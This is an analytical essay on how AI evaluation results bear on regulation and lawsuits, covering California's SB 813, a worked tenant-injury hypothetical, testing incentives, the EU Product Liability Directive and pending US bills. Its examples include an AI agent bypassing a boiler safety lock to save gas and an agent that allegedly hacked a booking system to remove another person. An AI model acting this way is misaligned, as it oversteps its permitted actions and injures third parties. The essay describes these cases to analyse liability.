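
Discretion lets a regulator weigh evidence that the law's drafters did not foresee. Officials can consider how the testers obtained a result, whether competitors' models give the same help, and whether a new safeguard has solved the problem. They can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department did. But a regulator with full discretion may act on poor evidence, or fail to act on good evidence because a minister dislikes the consequences.

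Those who favour disclosure alone argue that evaluations are too immature to justify anything stronger. They say that publication costs little, helps researchers improve the tests and avoids mistaken or politically motivated bans, and that customers can switch to a competitor after a bad report. This is a good argument for most risks, particularly those that fall on customers. It fails in the invented case because an epidemic would kill people who are not customers and cannot protect themselves by switching. Attackers might also use a detailed report to choose a model, so the developer would have good reason to redact the most important part.

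The best rule for the gravest risks would combine a short automatic delay with a reasoned decision about how long it should last. If a qualified evaluator found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to tell the regulator within 72 hours and delay the release for 30 days. The regulator could end the delay early if the developer fixed the problem. To extend it, the regulator would have to persuade a judge, who would hear sensitive evidence in private. Congress could build this rule from existing proposals, taking the deadline from Gottheimer's bill, the duty to report from the FRONTIER Act and the judge's role from Anthropic's draft.

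Such a rule would also need a default for when the 30 days pass without a decision. Gottheimer's bill would let the developer go ahead, which pressures the agency to finish but rewards a developer that is slow to answer questions. A fairer default would extend the deadline by one day for each day the developer kept the testers waiting.

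## What a passed or failed evaluation means in court

A penalty won by an attorney general does not compensate people injured by a model. They have to sue, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois give them no right to sue over a breach. A breach may still help them prove negligence, because California courts presume it when a defendant breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. But California's frontier law, SB 53, is about catastrophic risk, so this presumption would rarely fit a claim by one injured person.

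Most claims will therefore depend on ordinary injury law, where a developer's own test results may be the most important evidence. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that US law covers AI agents that act against instructions.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

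California's SB 813, the law on designating expert evaluators, originally offered legal protection for certified models. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the defendant was careless. Only claims of intentional misconduct would have survived.

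The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates this with an example involving certified software for self-driving vehicles. A company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the software developer liable.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took due care unless an injured person produced "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". The new clause protected developers but not the companies that used their models.

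Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill, and 21 individuals also supported it. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom argued for giving companies some legal protection in return for voluntarily accepting a higher standard of care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot" for audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that does not fear a lawsuit can be fully open about its practices.

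In their letters in the Senate analysis, opponents object to the original defence, not the presumption that replaced it. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good safety standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if a certifier sets a poor one. Three consumer and children's groups warned that a developer could recklessly cut corners and still escape liability. Committee staff added that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards.

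The presumption addresses much of this, because a victim with evidence of carelessness could still win. The concern about competition between certifiers remains, since even a lenient certificate would have given a developer an advantage. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and both it and the trade group TechNet complained that industry would have too little say.

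The bill stalled in 2025, and legislators deleted the presumption when they rewrote it in 2026, as the versions published by CalMatters show. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that added the clause on audits. By then the registered opponents were all business groups, and Children Now supported the bill. The consumer groups had apparently objected more to the legal protection than to outside verification.

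The final law has two rules on liability:

- **An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.** A jury can normally hear about the audit, but it can still find that the developer was careless.
- **Nobody is liable "solely" for missing a standard under the law.** An injured person cannot win just by showing that a model fell short of one. The word "solely" leaves room to use the shortfall as one piece of evidence among others.

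The first rule covers an audit that someone has "performed", whatever the result, so a developer could cite an audit that it failed. The injured person would presumably respond by citing the audit's findings. The audit must also follow "a standard identified under this chapter". The state agency has to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for evaluators, and these may include standards published by AI companies. A court may therefore have to decide whether an audit against a developer's own standard qualifies. The agency has until January 2028 to finish, so the rule will apply to few audits before then.

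### One injury under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a landlord in California uses an AI agent to run the heating in an apartment building. To save gas, the agent bypasses a safety lock on the boiler, and scalding water injures a tenant. Her medical costs and lost earnings come to $2 million. She sues the developer of the underlying model for negligence, and the developer points out that the model passed an outside audit three months earlier.

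**If the law has no rule on audits**, the tenant must show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her burns. She must also show the extent of her losses. The developer can offer the audit as evidence of care. She can reply that the auditor never tested how the model behaves around safety locks, and the jury decides how much weight to give the audit.

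Under the 2025 presumption, the developer would first show that the model was certified on the day of the accident. The parties might dispute this if the developer had updated the model since the audit, because each certifier had to specify which updates required a new certificate. The tenant would then need evidence of carelessness, such as an engineer's email warning about safety locks. If she had it, the presumption would, on the most natural reading, no longer apply, and she would have to prove the same things as before.

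The presumption would have changed less than you might expect from its name, because an injured person already has to prove negligence. It would have mattered most in weak or poorly funded cases, where a developer could have used its certificate to end the case early or settle it cheaply.

Under the 2026 text, the court assumes nothing in the developer's favour, and the tenant has to prove the same things she would without the rule. But the text declares the developer's audit relevant, so the developer doesn't have to argue that the jury should be allowed to hear about it, and the jury may take it more seriously.

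| Rule | What the developer shows | What the tenant must do | Effect of the clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on audits | Any evidence of care | Prove carelessness, causation and losses | The jury weighs it |
| 2025 presumption | A valid certificate on the day of the injury | Produce evidence of carelessness, then prove the same three points | The court assumes care until she produces that evidence |
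| 2026 text | Any evidence of care | Prove carelessness, causation and losses | The jury weighs it, and the statute confirms its relevance |

The tenant could also claim that the model was a defective product. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*, lists design defect and failure to warn, as well as negligence, among the claims in a lawsuit against xAI over sexualised images. The original affirmative defence would have defeated a design defect claim under strict liability, but a presumption of due care probably would not have, because such a claim does not depend on whether the developer was careful.

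The tenant would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. American courts have not settled whether it is one, but the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

### When the developer knew about a failed test

Now suppose the model failed. A month before release, an outside evaluator ran it through 200 simulated heating jobs, and it bypassed the safety lock in six of them, or 3 percent. The developer received the report and released the model without fixing the problem.

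The report shows that the developer could foresee this kind of accident. It also helps the tenant to argue that a fix was worth its cost, under the test that compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. Suppose customers use the model for 10,000 such jobs a year and one bypass in 1,000 causes an injury like hers. The expected harm is then:

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.001 × $2 million = $600,000 per year

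If a fix would have cost $100,000 a year, the developer was careless not to make it. The developer's best argument would be that the simulation exaggerated the problem. If the real rate of bypasses is a tenth of the rate in the test, the expected harm is $60,000, and the fix would have cost more than it saved. The case could therefore depend on how well the test represented real use (its external validity), which the EU Code asks evaluators to document.

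The report could also increase the damages. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded other people's safety. A report that managers read and ignored would support such a claim, though it would not be enough if they had reasonable grounds to doubt the result.

The tenant's lawyers can demand the report during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Trade secrecy usually doesn't block such a demand entirely, because a judge can limit who sees the secrets. The report would still not prove causation. If the boiler overheated because the agent misread a sensor, a test about safety locks would help the tenant little.

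### Whether this discourages testing

If a bad result can become evidence against a developer, its lawyers may prefer that nobody runs the test. The boiler case shows when this concern is justified. Suppose injured people would win 30 percent of the time against a developer that never tested, and 80 percent of the time against one that knew of the danger and did nothing. With expected harm of $600,000 a year, the developer would expect to pay $180,000 a year in damages if it never tested and $480,000 if it knew and did nothing.

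A developer that suspects a problem it could fix for $100,000 should test for it and fix it. If the fix costs $400,000, not testing is cheaper for the developer, even though the fix would prevent $600,000 of harm. The example leaves out the cost of the test and any punitive damages, but it shows that liability discourages testing mainly when the remedy is expensive, such as delaying a large model's release.

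A legal duty to test, which the EU already imposes for models with systemic risk, stops developers from choosing not to test. But a developer that fears a bad result can still choose an easy test, so the duty works best if an outsider chooses the method.

**Protected reporting** would keep some safety information out of lawsuits. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send reports on medical errors to patient safety organisations. Patients generally cannot use those reports in court, though they can still use their own medical records. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer's analysis for the regulator but not the raw test logs. This would encourage frank discussion of results more than it would encourage testing, because plaintiffs could still use the logs against the company. Protecting the logs as well would solve that problem, but the tenant would lose her best evidence.

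**Liability for failing to look** makes skipping a test more expensive. In negligence cases, courts already consider what a careful company would have known, so a developer that skips a test its competitors routinely run may be careless for that reason alone. If courts treated that developer as harshly as one that knew of the problem, its expected damages in the example would rise from $180,000 to $480,000, and the $400,000 fix would be worth making.

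The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable under hacking law if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The "reason to know" standard would remove much of the benefit of not testing, though prosecutors and courts would have to decide which warning signs a developer should have followed up.

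Strict liability goes furthest, because the developer pays whether or not it was careful, so a bad test result cannot add to the compensation it owes. In the example, the developer would expect to pay the full $600,000, so it would want to find the problem and make any fix that costs less. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

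Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable or liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. The main objection to strict liability is that a careful developer pays as much as a careless one, even when a criminal or a negligent customer contributed to the harm. Strict liability is also less effective for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for a trillion-dollar epidemic. The model bill would not help the tenant, because a single injury does not count as a catastrophe.

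For ordinary injuries, liability for failing to test is the most promising of these replies because it gives developers a reason to test without taking evidence away from victims. It requires some agreement on which tests a careful developer runs, and the standards that California's agency identifies could help establish that.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is due to apply strict liability to software that reaches the market on or after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless the developer supplies it commercially. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, and damage to private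 property or data.

If the boiler accident happened in Europe after that date, the tenant would have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her burns. She would not have to show that the developer was careless, so a clean audit would help the developer only as far as it suggested that the product was safe.

The developer could escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence depends on what was knowable in general, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to test. If researchers had already published a method that would have revealed the problem with safety locks, the defence would probably fail.

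A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This evidence could include evaluation reports. American plaintiffs are used to such access, but courts in much of Europe have traditionally ordered less disclosure.

The directive also tells courts to presume that a product was defective in four situations, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption:

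- The manufacturer does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The court can presume causation on the same basis.

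The directive does not settle whether a breach of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models can trigger the second presumption, and no court can have ruled on it yet. The duty most likely to qualify is the one in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include risks to public health and safety. A provider could reply that Article 55 regulates how a company manages risk but sets no safety requirement for the product. The duties on copyright and training-data summaries are very unlikely to qualify, because they do not protect anyone from injury. Departing from the Code of Practice would not be enough in itself, because the Code is voluntary.

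Even if Article 55 can trigger the presumption, it would probably not help the tenant, because it protects against large-scale harm, not a burn from one boiler. She would have a better argument based on the obvious malfunction or on technical complexity. A victim of an AI-assisted epidemic would have a much stronger argument under Article 55.

A breach can also help show that a product was defective when no presumption applies, because courts must consider relevant safety requirements when they decide whether it was. They must also consider recalls and other safety interventions by authorities, so if the Commission evaluated a model and had it withdrawn, injured people could use that decision in their own cases.

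### The House draft and the next Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, but several members of Congress want a broader right to sue. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. According to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026), it aims to help people harmed by AI systems claim damages from developers.

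Third parties have a particular difficulty because they never chose the product and have no contract with its maker. The tenant is one example, and Axios reports another from Australia, where a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person might have a claim against the user, the developer or a company in between, and a court would have to divide the responsibility.

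The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability theories such as design defect and failure to warn. Stone notes that individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue, and that companies that misuse AI tools could also be liable.

EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that when Democrats take control of Congress in January, they plan to pursue legislation that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and address company liability. If both the testing and liability measures pass, every required test could produce evidence for a future lawsuit, and Congress will have to decide, as California did, how much weight to give that evidence.
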